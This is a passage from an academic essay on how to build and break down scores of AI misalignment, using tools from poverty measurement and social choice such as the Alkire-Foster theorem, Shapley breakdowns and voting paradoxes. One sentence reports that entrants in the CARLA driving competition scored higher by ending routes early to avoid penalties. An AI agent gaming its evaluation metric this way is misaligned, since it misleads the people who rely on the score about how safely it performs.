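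Fleurbaey and Tungodden's compromise, the geometric Gini rule, sorts people from worst off to best off and gives each a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. The rule in the table with weights of one half, one quarter and so on applies the same idea to issues. It ignores empty issues, never exceeds 1 and never falls below half the worst issue score. But Sakamoto objects that such rules protect minorities too much and neglect the interests of the whole. When each weight is half the previous one, all the issues after the tenth together contribute less than 0.001.

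*A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2024) adds a penalty for uneven values to power means. When high values are bad and p = 1, the formula multiplies the average by 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). This keeps a lone grave conflict visible in the score, but it can violate monotonicity. If the car and the pedestrian have almost no conflict over the seven lesser issues, the adjusted score is about 0.70. If they conflict totally over those issues too, the score falls to 0.39 because the conflict is more even.

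Thresholds are simpler. Dauner (2024) describes a driving metric whose collision score is 0 after an at-fault collision with a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 0.5 after one with a traffic cone or similar object. Multiplying the other parts of a driving score by the collision score makes the total 0 whenever the collision score is 0, however well the car drives otherwise. A regulator could similarly reject any deployment with an issue score above 0.5, whatever the average. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a tiny measurement error near it can decide the outcome.

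A regulator could avoid committing to one rule by publishing several scores. IPSP's *On dashboards and indicators with TP2* (2026), a note on measuring social progress, argues that a single indicator requires hard ethical choices about what to include and how to combine it. It recommends several indicators because people disagree about those choices. A regulator could, for example, report the average beside the maximum. For the car and the pedestrian, these would be 0.09 and 0.70, which would show that there is one serious conflict despite the low average.

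### Importance and rates of exchange

The meaning of a weight depends on the formula that uses it. *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators* (Munda and Nardo, 2005) examines indices that combine several statistics about a country in a weighted sum. In such a sum, the weights set rates of exchange between the statistics. If one statistic has twice the weight of another, losing one point on the first is as bad as losing two on the second. The people who build these indices usually give larger weights to the statistics they consider more important, but someone can believe that safety matters more than speed without having any such rate in mind.

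The pairwise-conflict score has the same ambiguity. Kierans and colleagues define weights by how much agents care about each issue, but in their average the weights also determine how much conflict on one issue offsets conflict on another. In the car and pedestrian example, a decrease of 0.57 in conflict over red lights offsets an increase of 0.1 over pedestrian collisions. Total conflict over all seven lesser issues, with full agreement on pedestrian collisions, scores 0.12, while total conflict over pedestrian collisions, with full agreement on the rest, scores only 0.09. The formula therefore rates the dispute over the pedestrian's life as milder.

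Rates of exchange also depend on units. In an example from Munda and Nardo, a loss of one percentage point of protected species is worth 100 million euros of GDP. If the index uses GDP per person instead, the same judgment might become 100 euros per person, and the weight on GDP has to change although nobody has changed their mind about its importance. Converting the statistics to a common scale doesn't solve the problem, because the weights then depend on the conversion method.

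The CARLA driving competition replaced its penalty formula in March 2025 because participants had learned to score higher by ending a route early than by risking further infractions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty factor is 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions). The coefficient for hitting a pedestrian rose from 0.50 to 1.0, but a single such collision still halves the factor. An analyst who used the new coefficients as weights would make pedestrian collisions appear to matter twice as much as before.

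According to Munda and Nardo, the only consistent way to choose weights for a weighted sum is to ask people directly about rates of exchange. A respondent adjusts one of two situations until both seem equally good, and the analyst calculates the weights from several such judgments. For misalignment, the analyst could ask how much extra conflict over red lights the respondent would accept in return for slightly less conflict over pedestrian collisions. The method is demanding, and it doesn't work if the figures are uncertain, as conflict values usually are.

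Weights that express importance require a different kind of rule. One option is to compare two situations issue by issue and add up the weights of the issues on which each has less conflict. The situation with the larger total is judged less misaligned. This rule ignores the size of each difference, so it loses information about how severe conflicts are. It also wouldn't change the verdict for the car and the pedestrian, because the seven lesser issues have a combined weight of 1.00, against 0.70 for pedestrian collisions. Anyone who rejects that verdict has to change the weights as well as the rule.

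A variable's actual influence on an index is also distinct from its stated weight. *Weights and Importance in Composite Indicators* uses the Pearson correlation ratio to examine how closely stated weights match each variable's importance in practice. The two can easily differ in a misalignment score. If five deployments have the same score on one issue, that issue cannot affect their order, however large its weight.

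### Exaggeration and who sets the weights

An agent's weights can add up to any total, so agents who report their own weights can exaggerate some without lowering others. Suppose the car and the pedestrian are in total conflict over all eight issues, and the pedestrian wants a regulator to notice. If the pedestrian claims a weight of 1 on every issue, the score rises from 0.21 to 0.57. If the car's developer does the same, the score reaches 1, and a collision has the same weight as a missed stop sign.

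A developer is more likely to want a low score, and the geometric mean makes a low score easy to get. If the developer declares the car's weight on pedestrian collisions to be 0.01 instead of 0.50, the score for that issue falls from 0.70 to 0.10. Declaring a weight of 0 on every issue eliminates all measured conflict between the car and the pedestrian. The arithmetic mean would limit this effect because the pedestrian's weights would still count for half.

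If each agent's weights must add up to 1, an agent can exaggerate one issue only by giving less weight to others, but this doesn't prevent exaggeration. Suppose the overall score is the sum of the issue scores, and the only conflict is over pedestrian collisions. A pedestrian who moves all their weight to that issue raises the score from 0.35 to 0.43 and loses nothing by neglecting issues without conflict.

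In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes, meaning how far the decision affects their interests. This principle sets weights without relying on what people say about themselves, and feeling strongly about an issue is not enough to gain power. Under it, equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in national elections, and people with nothing at stake should have no vote.

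They give three arguments for this. The first appeals to equal respect, because equal votes let people who are barely affected overrule those with much to lose. The second appeals to autonomy, which increases when people have more control over the decisions that affect them most. The third is a theorem about choosing between two options. If each person's vote is weighted by how much they stand to gain or lose, and everyone votes according to their interests, the weighted majority always chooses the option with the greater total benefit. For example, two residents might each gain 1 from a new route for delivery robots while a third loses 5. A simple majority approves the route, but the weighted vote rejects it by 5 to 2. The theorem also allows extra weight for benefits to worse-off people.

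Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that estimating people's stakes doesn't make a vote unnecessary, because we often know roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which option they prefer. They add that once the weights are fixed, a weighted majority vote is no easier to manipulate than an ordinary one. For a misalignment score, an outside body could similarly estimate the stakes while the agents report only their goals. The body would need a view about which interests count, and agents could still misreport their goals.

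Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle* that weighting votes by this principle faces serious objections, and they defend a rival criterion that they think fits better with personal autonomy. The principle is also about power, whereas a misalignment score only measures conflict. It becomes relevant if a regulator acts on the score, because the weights then determine whose conflicts the regulator attends to.

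Stakes in this sense are about human flourishing, so software such as the shopping recommender would presumably have none. The geometric mean would then give zero weight to every conflict between a human and such a system. An analyst who wants weights to represent these stakes therefore needs another way to combine them. For pairs of one human and one AI, the simplest is to use the human's weight alone.

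## Breaking the score down by group and by issue

A regulator cannot tell from an overall score of 0.26 who is in conflict or over what. These details matter, for example, to developers who hire people to judge whether a chatbot's replies are safe, because they need to know which kinds of people disagree so that they can recruit enough of each.

### Conflict within and between groups

Subgroup decomposability requires an overall score to be the size-weighted sum of its subgroups' scores. Many poverty indices meet this requirement because whether a household in one region lacks clean water doesn't depend on anyone in another region. Alkire and Foster (2019) compute an index for Cameroon in *The Role of Inequality in Poverty Measurement* that ranges from 1.5 in the capital, Yaoundé, to 48.0 in the Extrême-Nord region. The national figure of 24.3 is the population-weighted average of the 12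 regional figures.

A population's score cannot be calculated from its groups' scores and sizes alone, because agents in different groups can also conflict. Suppose two groups of 50 agents have no internal conflict and every weight is 1. If both groups hold the same goal, the merged population scores 0. If their goals are mutually exclusive, 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs are in conflict and the merged population scores 0.505. The group scores and sizes are the same in both cases. This argument applies to any score that is 0 without conflict and above 0 when two united groups oppose each other.

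The pairwise-conflict score also violates subgroup consistency, a weaker property that requires the overall score to rise if one group's score rises and the other's stays constant. If ten members of the first group adopt the second group's goal, the first group's internal score rises from 0 to 0.33 and the second group's stays at 0, but the overall score falls from 0.505 to 0.485. This is because each of the ten stops conflicting with 50 members of the second group and starts conflicting with only 40 members of the first.

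An exact breakdown by group therefore needs an additional term for conflict between groups. Sorting the pairs by the groups they come from gives this formula, which Kierans and colleagues do not state:

overall score = Σ [n(g) × (n(g) − 1) / (N × (N − 1))] × S(g) + Σ [2 × n(g) × n(h) / (N × (N − 1))] × B(g, h)

The first sum covers every group and the second covers every pair of different groups. N is the number of agents, n(g) is the size of group g, and S(g) is that group's score on its own. B(g, h) is the average weighted conflict between a member of g and a member of h. The fractions in brackets are the probabilities of drawing each kind of pair, so they add up to 1.

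The formula works for each issue separately and for the average over issues, so we can split the score by group and by issue at the same time. In the shopping example, the retailer and its recommender can form one group and the customer the other.

| Issue | Between retailer and recommender | Between customer and the other two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | 0.016 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| Household goods | 0.042 | 0.170 | 0.212 |
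| Total | 0.058 | 0.199 | 0.257 |

Two-thirds of the overall score comes from a single cell, the customer's conflict with the company's side over household goods.

The between-group total depends heavily on how finely the analyst divides the population. In a large population, half of all pairs are between groups if there are two equal groups, 90% if there are ten, and 100% if every agent is its own group. The claim that most conflict is between groups therefore means little by itself. Comparing the averages S(g) and B(g, h) is more informative, because they do not automatically grow with the number of groups.

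*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) compares agreement within and between groups of people who rate text for AI developers. The paper divides the agreement among a group's members by the agreement between members and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means that the group has a distinct view. One of the paper's datasets contains 104 people's safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. To see how the ratio differs from an overall score, suppose agreement is 1 minus conflict, and two large groups of equal size have an average conflict of 0.3 both within each group and between them. The overall score is 0.3, and the ratio is 0.7/0.7, or 1. If conflict is instead 0 within each group and 0.6 between them, the overall score is still 0.3, but the ratio is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

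Small groups can look distinctive by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues test for this by randomly reassigning the raters' demographic profiles while leaving their ratings in place. If random groups often produce a ratio as extreme as the real one, the result is probably due to chance. The choice of groups also matters, because checking each characteristic separately can miss disagreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite an earlier study in which safety ratings differed little by race or by gender, but did differ between groups defined by both.

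### Assigning responsibility to a group

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use a similar split to study unfair decisions by algorithms, such as predictions of who will repay a loan. They assign each person a benefit from the decision and measure how unequal the benefits are, using measures that divide exactly into inequality within groups and between groups. The between-group part is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average benefit, so it requires only group averages and sizes. Goals usually have no average, so a misalignment score has to measure conflict between members of different groups directly.

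They also warn that reducing only the between-group part can increase unfairness overall. In their tests, some existing methods for training fair algorithms had this effect because inequality within groups grew. The same can happen with misalignment. Suppose half of each of the two opposed groups of 50 adopts a compromise that conflicts totally with both original goals. Average conflict between the groups falls from 1 to 0.75, which a regulator who tracked only that figure would report as progress. However, each group now has an internal score of 0.51, and the overall score rises from 0.505 to 0.631.

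Even with the full formula, there is no neutral way to decide which of two groups drives the score, because conflict between them belongs to both. One convention gives each group the average conflict its members face with everyone else, inside and outside the group. Weighted by group size, these figures add up to the overall score. In the earlier example of a thousand united people and one hostile AI, the AI's figure is 1 and the humans' is 0.001, so the AI stands out even though the overall score is only 0.002. But the figures would be the same if the AI were reasonable and the thousand people were wrong. A group's figure can also change when only outsiders change their goals, so this convention does not restore subgroup decomposability.

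A score could satisfy subgroup decomposability by comparing every agent with a fixed standard, such as a published code of conduct. Each agent would then have its own figure regardless of what the others wanted, as each household does in a poverty index. The score would measure departure from the code, so two groups that each followed half of it could strongly oppose each other without affecting the result.

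### The breakdown by issue

The pairwise-conflict score is an average of issue scores, so it breaks down exactly by issue. Poverty researchers value the corresponding property because places with similar overall poverty can have different problems. In the Cameroon data, the regions of Adamaoua and Est have almost the same overall poverty, at 31.5 and 30.7. But 27.0% of people in Adamaoua are poor and live with a child who is missing school, compared with 19.6% in Est. For poor sanitation, the figures are 40.7% in Adamaoua and 49.3% in Est. A government that saw only the overall index would have no reason to treat the two regions differently.

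Two deployments with the same misalignment score could need different remedies, one for privacy and the other for spending. Breaking the score down by issue would show this difference, but it would not show whether the same people lose on both issues, because each issue's part of the score is calculated separately.

Datt (2017), in *Distribution-sensitive multidimensional poverty measures with an application to India*, argues that such overlap should matter. A family that is already hungry and in poor health may find it much harder to cope when a child leaves school, and several disadvantages together can trap people in poverty. Datt cites trials in six countries where a program that combined a productive asset with training, savings support and help with food or health had lasting benefits for very poor households. This result is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove it, because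 the trials did not test whether each component was necessary.

The argument extends to people affected by AI. Someone whose assistant ignores their wishes about privacy, spending and scheduling may be worse off than three people who each have one of these complaints. It is less clear that burdens compound for software, because missing three sales targets does not make a recommender less able to withstand missing a fourth.

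### Alkire and Foster's theorem

The properties that Alkire and Foster proved incompatible for poverty indices are an exact breakdown by issue and strict sensitivity to burdens piling up on the same people. To apply the theorem to misalignment, let "deprived" mean that an agent's goal is thwarted on an issue, and let "poor" mean that the agent is thwarted on enough issues to count. The two axioms then read as follows:

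- *Dimensional breakdown*: once it is settled which agents count as poor, the overall measure is a weighted sum of parts, one per issue. Each part depends only on what happens on its own issue. It is 0 if no poor agent is thwarted there and positive otherwise.
- *Dimensional transfer*: suppose one poor agent is thwarted on every issue where another poor agent is, and on at least two more. If some but not all of the extra burdens pass to the other agent, the overall measure must fall.

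The second axiom keeps the number of poor agents and the total number of burdens fixed, so it covers only changes in how the burdens are shared. Alkire and Foster limit it deliberately, because equality alone doesn't make an outcome good. If everyone were deprived of everything, there would be no inequality, but poverty would be as high as possible.

Suppose agent A is thwarted on privacy, spending and scheduling, while agent B is thwarted only on privacy. The burden on spending then moves from A to B. Both agents count as poor throughout, and the three issues have equal weight.

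| | Privacy | Spending | Scheduling | Share of issues thwarted | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, before | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B, before | Yes | No | No | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| A, after | Yes | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| B, after | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.44 |

Both agents are still thwarted on privacy, one on spending and one on scheduling, so every issue's rate is unchanged. The average share of issues thwarted, or average count, stays at 0.67. The average of the squared shares, which Alkire and Foster call the squared count, falls from 0.56 to 0.44. Of the two, only the squared count therefore satisfies dimensional transfer in this case.

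It might seem that a cleverer formula could respond to the change and still have a breakdown by issue. The proof rules this out in three steps:

1. Only the spending column changes when the burden passes from A to B. Under dimensional breakdown, any change in the overall measure must therefore come from the spending part.
2. Now imagine a second case that is identical except that B is also thwarted on scheduling from the start. A begins with all three burdens and B with privacy and scheduling. After the spending burden passes to B, B has all three and A has privacy and scheduling. The two agents have simply traded places, so by anonymity the overall measure is the same as before.
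3. The spending column is the same in both cases, before and after. Since the spending part does not change in the second case, it cannot change in the first. The overall measure therefore stays constant in the first case, but dimensional transfer requires it to fall.

The proof uses only anonymity and the two axioms, so it covers every formula, including ones that record degrees of deprivation. It doesn't require subgroup decomposability, which the pairwise-conflict score lacks. The proof also shows that a measure with a breakdown by issue can't rise in the first case. Its value can't depend on whether burdens pile up on the same agents, even if its designer would prefer to concentrate them on a few.

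In a 2016 paper that contains an earlier version of the theorem, Alkire and Foster trace the idea to Prasanta Pattanaik, Sanjay Reddy and Yongsheng Xu. Those three had shown that a stronger form of separation between dimensions makes all such exchanges irrelevant, which they called a "disturbing consequence". Alkire and Foster's version applies to more measures because it allows the breakdown to use information about who is poor.

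Someone could reject dimensional transfer instead. The axiom counts an exchange as an improvement even though it imposes a new burden on B, who was already poor. Alkire and Foster acknowledge that this may seem too extreme, and they also note the opposite objection, that the axiom doesn't go far enough because it ignores burdens passed to people who aren't poor. For misalignment, the first objection is strong if B never agreed to the burden. However, the axiom only ranks the two outcomes and doesn't imply that anyone may produce the better one by harming B.

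### What the translation assumes

The theorem requires a table with one row per agent and one column per issue, but the pairwise model assigns conflict values to pairs of agents. To build this table, an analyst has to decide when an agent is thwarted. One rule would count an agent as thwarted when its average conflict with the other agents exceeds 0.5. In the shopping example, the averages on household goods are 0.7 for the customer, 0.6 for the recommender and 0.4 for the retailer. The customer and the recommender would both count as thwarted, even though the recommender makes its sale and the customer loses the money. Conflict values are symmetric, so they cannot show who wins. Identifying thwarted agents properly requires outcome data, which the model does not include.

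Symmetry also means that any conflict between A and B would affect both equally, so the example needs a third party. Suppose an AI system is in total conflict with A over all three issues and with B over privacy only, while A and B are compatible and all weights are 1. Then suppose the AI system's conflict over spending is with B instead of A. In both cases, four of the nine combinations of pair and issue are in conflict, so the pairwise-conflict score stays at 0.44.

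The proof's three steps also apply directly to these conflict values, without any rule about who is thwarted or poor, so any misalignment score that satisfies anonymity and issue breakdown must treat the two situations as equally bad. This application does not appear in Alkire and Foster's work, but it needs fewer assumptions than the translation from poverty. Dropping anonymity between humans and AIs would not avoid the result, because the proof requires only that A and B be interchangeable, and both could be human.

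An analyst who does use the poverty framework must also decide who counts as poor. There are three main options:

- *Union*: an agent is poor if it is thwarted on at least one issue.
- *Intersection*: an agent is poor only if it is thwarted on every issue.
- *Intermediate cutoff*: an agent is poor if it is thwarted on some minimum share of the issues, such as a third.

Under intersection, all poor agents have the same burdens, so they have nothing to exchange. The theorem then has no effect, but the measure leaves out anyone who gets their way on even one issue.

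A cutoff can reverse verdicts. Suppose agents count as poor only if they are thwarted on at least two of the three issues. B is then not poor until it takes on the spending burden, so dimensional transfer no longer applies. If the measure ignores the burdens of agents who aren't poor, sharing the burdens more evenly between A and B raises the average count from 0.50 to 0.67. Conversely, moving a burden from B to A, so that A has three, lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.50, because B falls below the cutoff and its remaining burden is no longer counted.

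Datt objects to cutoffs partly for this reason and argues for the union approach. In Indian survey data from 2005–06, about 47% of people were poor under a cutoff of one-third of the weighted indicators. Another 41% had some deprivations but too few to meet the cutoff. Including them raised the average count by 29%, from 0.243 to 0.314.

Alkire and Foster reply that the union approach classifies 93.6% of Cameroon's population as poor, which does not help set priorities. Datt answers that governments can count everyone and still direct aid to people with the most deprivations. For misalignment, Datt's position seems safer for a score, and Alkire and Foster's seems safer for a headline figure on how many people are affected. Almost everyone is at odds with someone about something, so a count of all thwarted agents would include nearly the whole population. In a score, however, a cutoff based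 on the number of issues would ignore a person with one very serious conflict, unless that issue had enough weight to meet the cutoff alone.

### Shapley breakdowns

Datt accepts that a measure sensitive to piling up has no exact breakdown of the usual kind, and proposes a substitute based on the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a total among the things that jointly produced it. The analyst removes the issues one at a time and records how far the measure drops at each step. After repeating this for every possible order, the analyst averages the drops for each issue.

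For agent A before the exchange, removing the three burdens in turn lowers the squared share from 1 to 4/9, then to 1/9, then to 0, giving drops of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Across all removal orders, each issue comes first, second and third equally often, so each contributes the average drop, 1/3. Doing the same for B and averaging over the two agents gives the contributions below.

| Issue | Share of agents thwarted, before and after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
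|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Spending | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Scheduling | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Squared count | | 0.56 | 0.44 |

The contributions add up exactly, but scheduling's contribution falls by a third even though A is still the only agent thwarted on that issue. It falls because A now has fewer burdens on other issues. A team responsible for scheduling would appear to have made progress because of a change in spending.

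Alkire and Foster raise a different problem, using the United Nations Development Programme's global poverty index. The index gives a third of the total weight each to health (two indicators), education (two) and living standards (six). Suppose two people are both deprived in nutrition, one of the health indicators. One is also deprived on both education indicators, and the other on all six living standards indicators. Each person's deprivations carry half of the total weight, so nutrition should presumably account for the same share of each person's poverty.

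With the average count, nutrition's share is one-third for both people. If the measure raises each person's share of deprivations to some other power, the Shapley method usually gives different answers for the two. Nutrition's share stays at one-third for the person without education. For the other person, direct calculation gives 31% with a power of 3 and 28% with a power of 4, and the share approaches one-seventh as the power grows very large. The two people differ only in how many indicators their second area of hardship contains. This sensitivity to the number of indicators would be a serious defect in a misalignment score, because analysts have wide freedom in dividing an area of conflict into issues.

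The squared count is an exception. For a power of 2, nutrition's share is one-third for both people, and Alkire and Foster prove that the Shapley method reduces to a simple formula:

contribution of an issue = weight × share of agents who are poor and thwarted on it × average share of issues on which those agents are thwarted

The first two factors give the issue's contribution to the average count. The third increases the contribution of issues whose victims have many other burdens. In the example, scheduling contributes 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 before the exchange and 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/3 after it. A change in spending can still affect scheduling's contribution, and the theorem implies that no breakdown of a measure satisfying dimensional transfer could always prevent such effects, but the formula shows where the effect comes from. The formula also makes the calculation easy, whereas the general method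 must consider every combination of issues. Datt regards that as a minor obstacle for modern computers, since ten issues have only 1,024 combinations.

### Several measures together

By 2019, Alkire and Foster were less satisfied with their earlier advice to track inequality among the poor separately, because inequality would then affect comparisons of poverty without helping to explain them. They now propose publishing three measures together, along with the Shapley breakdown of the squared count. The figures below come from a 2014 survey of Cameroon and use a cutoff of one-third, with every value multiplied by 100.

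| Measure | Cameroon | Ouest region | Sud-Ouest region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are poor | 45.3 | 33.2 | 32.0 |
| Average count, with people who aren't poor counted as 0 | 24.3 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Squared count, with people who aren't poor counted as 0 | 14.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 |

Ouest is slightly poorer than Sud-Ouest by the first two measures and slightly less poor by the third, because deprivations in Sud-Ouest are more concentrated. No other pair of the 12 regions changes order. The breakdown by indicator also changes little. Missing school accounts for 12.1% of the average count and 13.4% of the squared count, since poor people in households with a child out of school tend to have many other deprivations. The share for cooking fuel falls from 10.2% to 9.4%. So a government in Cameroon that used only the average count would have reached nearly the same conclusions.

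A change in the order of two regions is better evidence than a change in their ratio that it matters whether deprivations fall on the same people. This is because cubing each person's share of deprivations stretches ratios even where there is no inequality. Datt's results for India seem to show a larger effect, with poverty in the state of Bihar 3.5 times that in Kerala by the average count and 17 times as high by the cubed measure. But if everyone in each state had exactly the state's average number of deprivations, the ratio would rise even more, from 3.5 to about 43.

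A regulator could publish the same three measures for misalignment: the share of agents thwarted on enough issues to count, the average count and the squared count. It could also publish the pairwise-conflict score and its breakdown by issue, which use information about the degree of conflict that a yes-or-no count discards. For A and B, the average count would show no change and the squared count would show an improvement. A report can include both, but a legal maximum would have to specify which one applies.

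## Averaging over agents first or over issues first

Consider a table with one row per agent and one column per issue. An analyst can reduce it to a single number in two ways, which Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011) call row-first and column-first in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*. A row-first procedure summarizes each agent across all issues and then combines those summaries. A column-first procedure summarizes each issue across all agents and then combines those summaries.

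The pairwise-conflict score is column-first, with a row for each pair of agents. It takes an ordinary average at both steps, so the order doesn't affect it. The order can matter if either step uses a majority vote, a threshold or a maximum instead.

### Anscombe's paradox

Suppose five people answer yes or no to three questions about how an AI should behave, and the AI adopts the majority's answer to each question. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the following pattern of answers to illustrate a paradox named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe.

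| | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Disagreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Yes | No | No | 0.67 |
| Person 2 | No | Yes | No | 0.67 |
| Person 3 | No | No | Yes | 0.67 |
| Person 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Person 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Disagreement with the AI | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The AI looks fully aligned when scored by issue, since it sides with three of the five people on each one. But it is misaligned with most people when scored by person, because persons 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with it on two of the three issues. This is an example of Anscombe's paradox, in which most people disagree with the issue-by-issue majority on most issues.

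The average disagreement is 0.4 in either order, because both calculations count the same six disagreements among 15 answers. But the average doesn't show that two people get everything they want while the other three mostly lose.

Other AIs would do better by person and worse by issue:

| AI's answers | Issues on which it sides with the majority | People it agrees with on most issues | Average disagreement |
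|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 0.40 |
| Yes, yes, no | 2 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 0.47 |
| No, no, no | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 0.60 |

A developer who minimized average disagreement would choose the first AI, although the second agrees with twice as many people on most issues. However, the second AI disagrees with person 3 on every issue.

Baharav and colleagues prove that if everyone weights the issues in the same way, there is always a set of answers that at least as many people support as oppose and that matches the majority on issues with more than half of the total weight. This guarantee fails if people weight the issues differently. Even with only two different sets of weights in the population, every set of answers with that much support can be arbitrarily far from the majority's.

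### Ostrogorski's paradox

According to *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Ostrogorski's paradox occurs when most voters support a party whose position most voters reject on most issues. Suppose the five people above choose between a Yes party and a No party, and each votes for the party they agree with on more issues. The No party wins by three votes to two, even though on each issue, most of them agree with the Yes party.

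Baharav and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any case where the majority's answers lose a vote to another set of answers. Anscombe's paradox is then the special case where the winning answers are the exact opposite of the majority's.

Anscombe's paradox can disappear even when a majority would still vote for a different AI. Suppose we add a fourth issue on which all five people say yes. An AI that says yes to everything now disagrees with persons 1, 2 and 3 on exactly half of the issues, so the paradox no longer occurs. But those three people would still outvote the other two in favor of an AI that said no to the first three issues and yes to the fourth. Adding an uncontroversial question to an alignment test can therefore improve the result by person without removing any existing disagreement.

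### The three-fourths rule

Under Wagner's three-fourths rule, Anscombe's paradox cannot occur when the majorities on the issues average at least 75%. In the example with three issues, they average 60%.

If more than half of the people each disagreed with the AI on more than half of the issues, more than a quarter of all the answers in the table would conflict with the AI's. This can't happen when the AI sides with the majority on every issue and the majorities average at least 75%, because at most a quarter of the answers then conflict. The same is true of any AI that agrees with at least 75% of the answers, even if it doesn't always side with the majority.

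The threshold can't be much lower. With 101 people and 101 issues, 51 people could each disagree with the majority on 51 issues while the other 50 agreed with it on everything. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the issues, the average majority would be 74.5%, and the paradox would still occur. But a lower average doesn't make the paradox inevitable. If three people say yes to everything and two say no to everything, majorities average 60%, but the AI that says yes to everything agrees completely with most people.

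A regulator might want to protect more than half of the population. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) describes a generalization in which an average majority of 1 − α/2 keeps the share of people who disagree on most issues below α. Keeping that share below 10% would take an average majority of 95%. Real opinions are often much more divided than that. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) finds no clear majority in 56.8% of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions.

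*Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) reports another sufficient condition, which Laffond and Lainé proved. The paradox cannot occur if every two people differ on less than about 41.4% of the issues. In the example, persons 1 and 2 differ on 67%.

Baharav and colleagues extend the three-fourths rule to weighted issues, including cases where each person has different weights. They require each person's weights to add up to 1, but Kierans and colleagues do not. Without that requirement, the rule can fail. Suppose two people with weights of 1 agree with an AI on everything, and three people with weights of 0.1 disagree with it on everything. Agreement with the AI then accounts for 87% of the total weight, even though most of the people disagree with it.

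A high average majority does not rule out Ostrogorski's paradox in the broader sense. A vote between two sets of answers depends only on the issues where they differ, so adding unanimous issues can raise the average without preventing the paradox. If we add two unanimous issues to the original three, the average majority is 76%, but the majority's answers still lose to a set that reverses the first three. Baharav and colleagues prove that a majority of at least 75% on every issue rules out the paradox, provided everyone gives the issues the same weights.

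### Rules that give the same answer in both orders

The average belongs to a larger family of rules for which the order doesn't matter. *On noncontinuous bisymmetric strictly monotone operations* (2026) describes rules that transform each value with an increasing function f, take a weighted sum, and then reverse the transformation. With weights a(i) for agents and b(j) for issues, both orders give:

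overall value = f⁻¹( Σ a(i) × b(j) × f(x(i, j)) )

Here x(i, j) is agent i's value on issue j, and the sum covers all agents and issues. Power means fit this formula if the analyst uses the same order p for agents and for issues. If the analyst uses different rules for the two, averaging over agents first usually gives a different score from averaging over issues first, as the table shows for the five people and the AI that always says yes.

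| Rule for people | Rule for issues | Combining people first | Combining issues first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Power mean, p = 2 | Power mean, p = 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Maximum | Maximum | 1 | 1 |
| Average | Power mean, p = 2 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Average | Maximum | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Majority | Majority | Aligned | Misaligned |

The fifth row matters to anyone who wants a score that highlights the worst issue. Combining people first gives the group's disagreement on its worst issue. Combining issues first gives the average of each person's worst disagreement, which is higher here because the three dissenters object to different issues.

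With yes-or-no verdicts, fewer attractive rules give the same result in both orders. *Approximate polymorphisms* (2021) notes that dictatorship does so whatever rule the analyst combines it with. If one person's row decides everything, the analyst can select that row before or after combining the issues and get the same result. *Generalized polymorphisms* (2023) explains that some rules always give the same result in both orders only when paired with a dictatorship, a reversed dictatorship or a rule with a constant verdict.

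Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003) study this question for measures of poverty in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*. They consider the row-first procedure conceptually sound, but researchers who have only aggregate data often have to work column-first. They show that the two procedures are guaranteed to agree only under "extremely stringent conditions".

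Agreement also has a cost, which follows from a theorem by Pattanaik and colleagues that preceded Alkire and Foster's. They prove that no anonymous column-first measure of deprivation satisfies both of these properties:

- *Non-invariance*: in at least one case, exchanging two people's values on a single issue changes the overall verdict.
- *Positive responsiveness*: the overall measure rises if the summary for at least one issue rises and none falls.

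A measure that gives the same value in both orders is also a column-first measure, so the theorem above applies to it. If it is anonymous and positively responsive, it cannot take account of who bears which burdens. Alkire and Foster's theorem has a similar consequence, but the theorem above doesn't require the overall measure to be a weighted sum.

Non-invariance is a weak requirement, because a single exchange that changes the verdict in either direction satisfies it. Pattanaik and colleagues, like Datt, appeal to the way one burden can make another more harmful. They note that row-first procedures can satisfy every property that applies to them. The practical obstacle is that a row-first procedure requires data about the same people on every issue.

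The choice of order also arises outside the measurement of poverty and misalignment. *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question* (Li, Rohde and Wakker, 2026) connects it with debates about decisions that involve both risk and time.

### Survey-based alignment scores

Many researchers measure alignment by giving a language model questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with the public's. Most of their scores are column-first. An early example is OpinionQA, a 2023 benchmark by Santurkar and colleagues. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, it used 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to test nine models, with this score:

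alignment = average over questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

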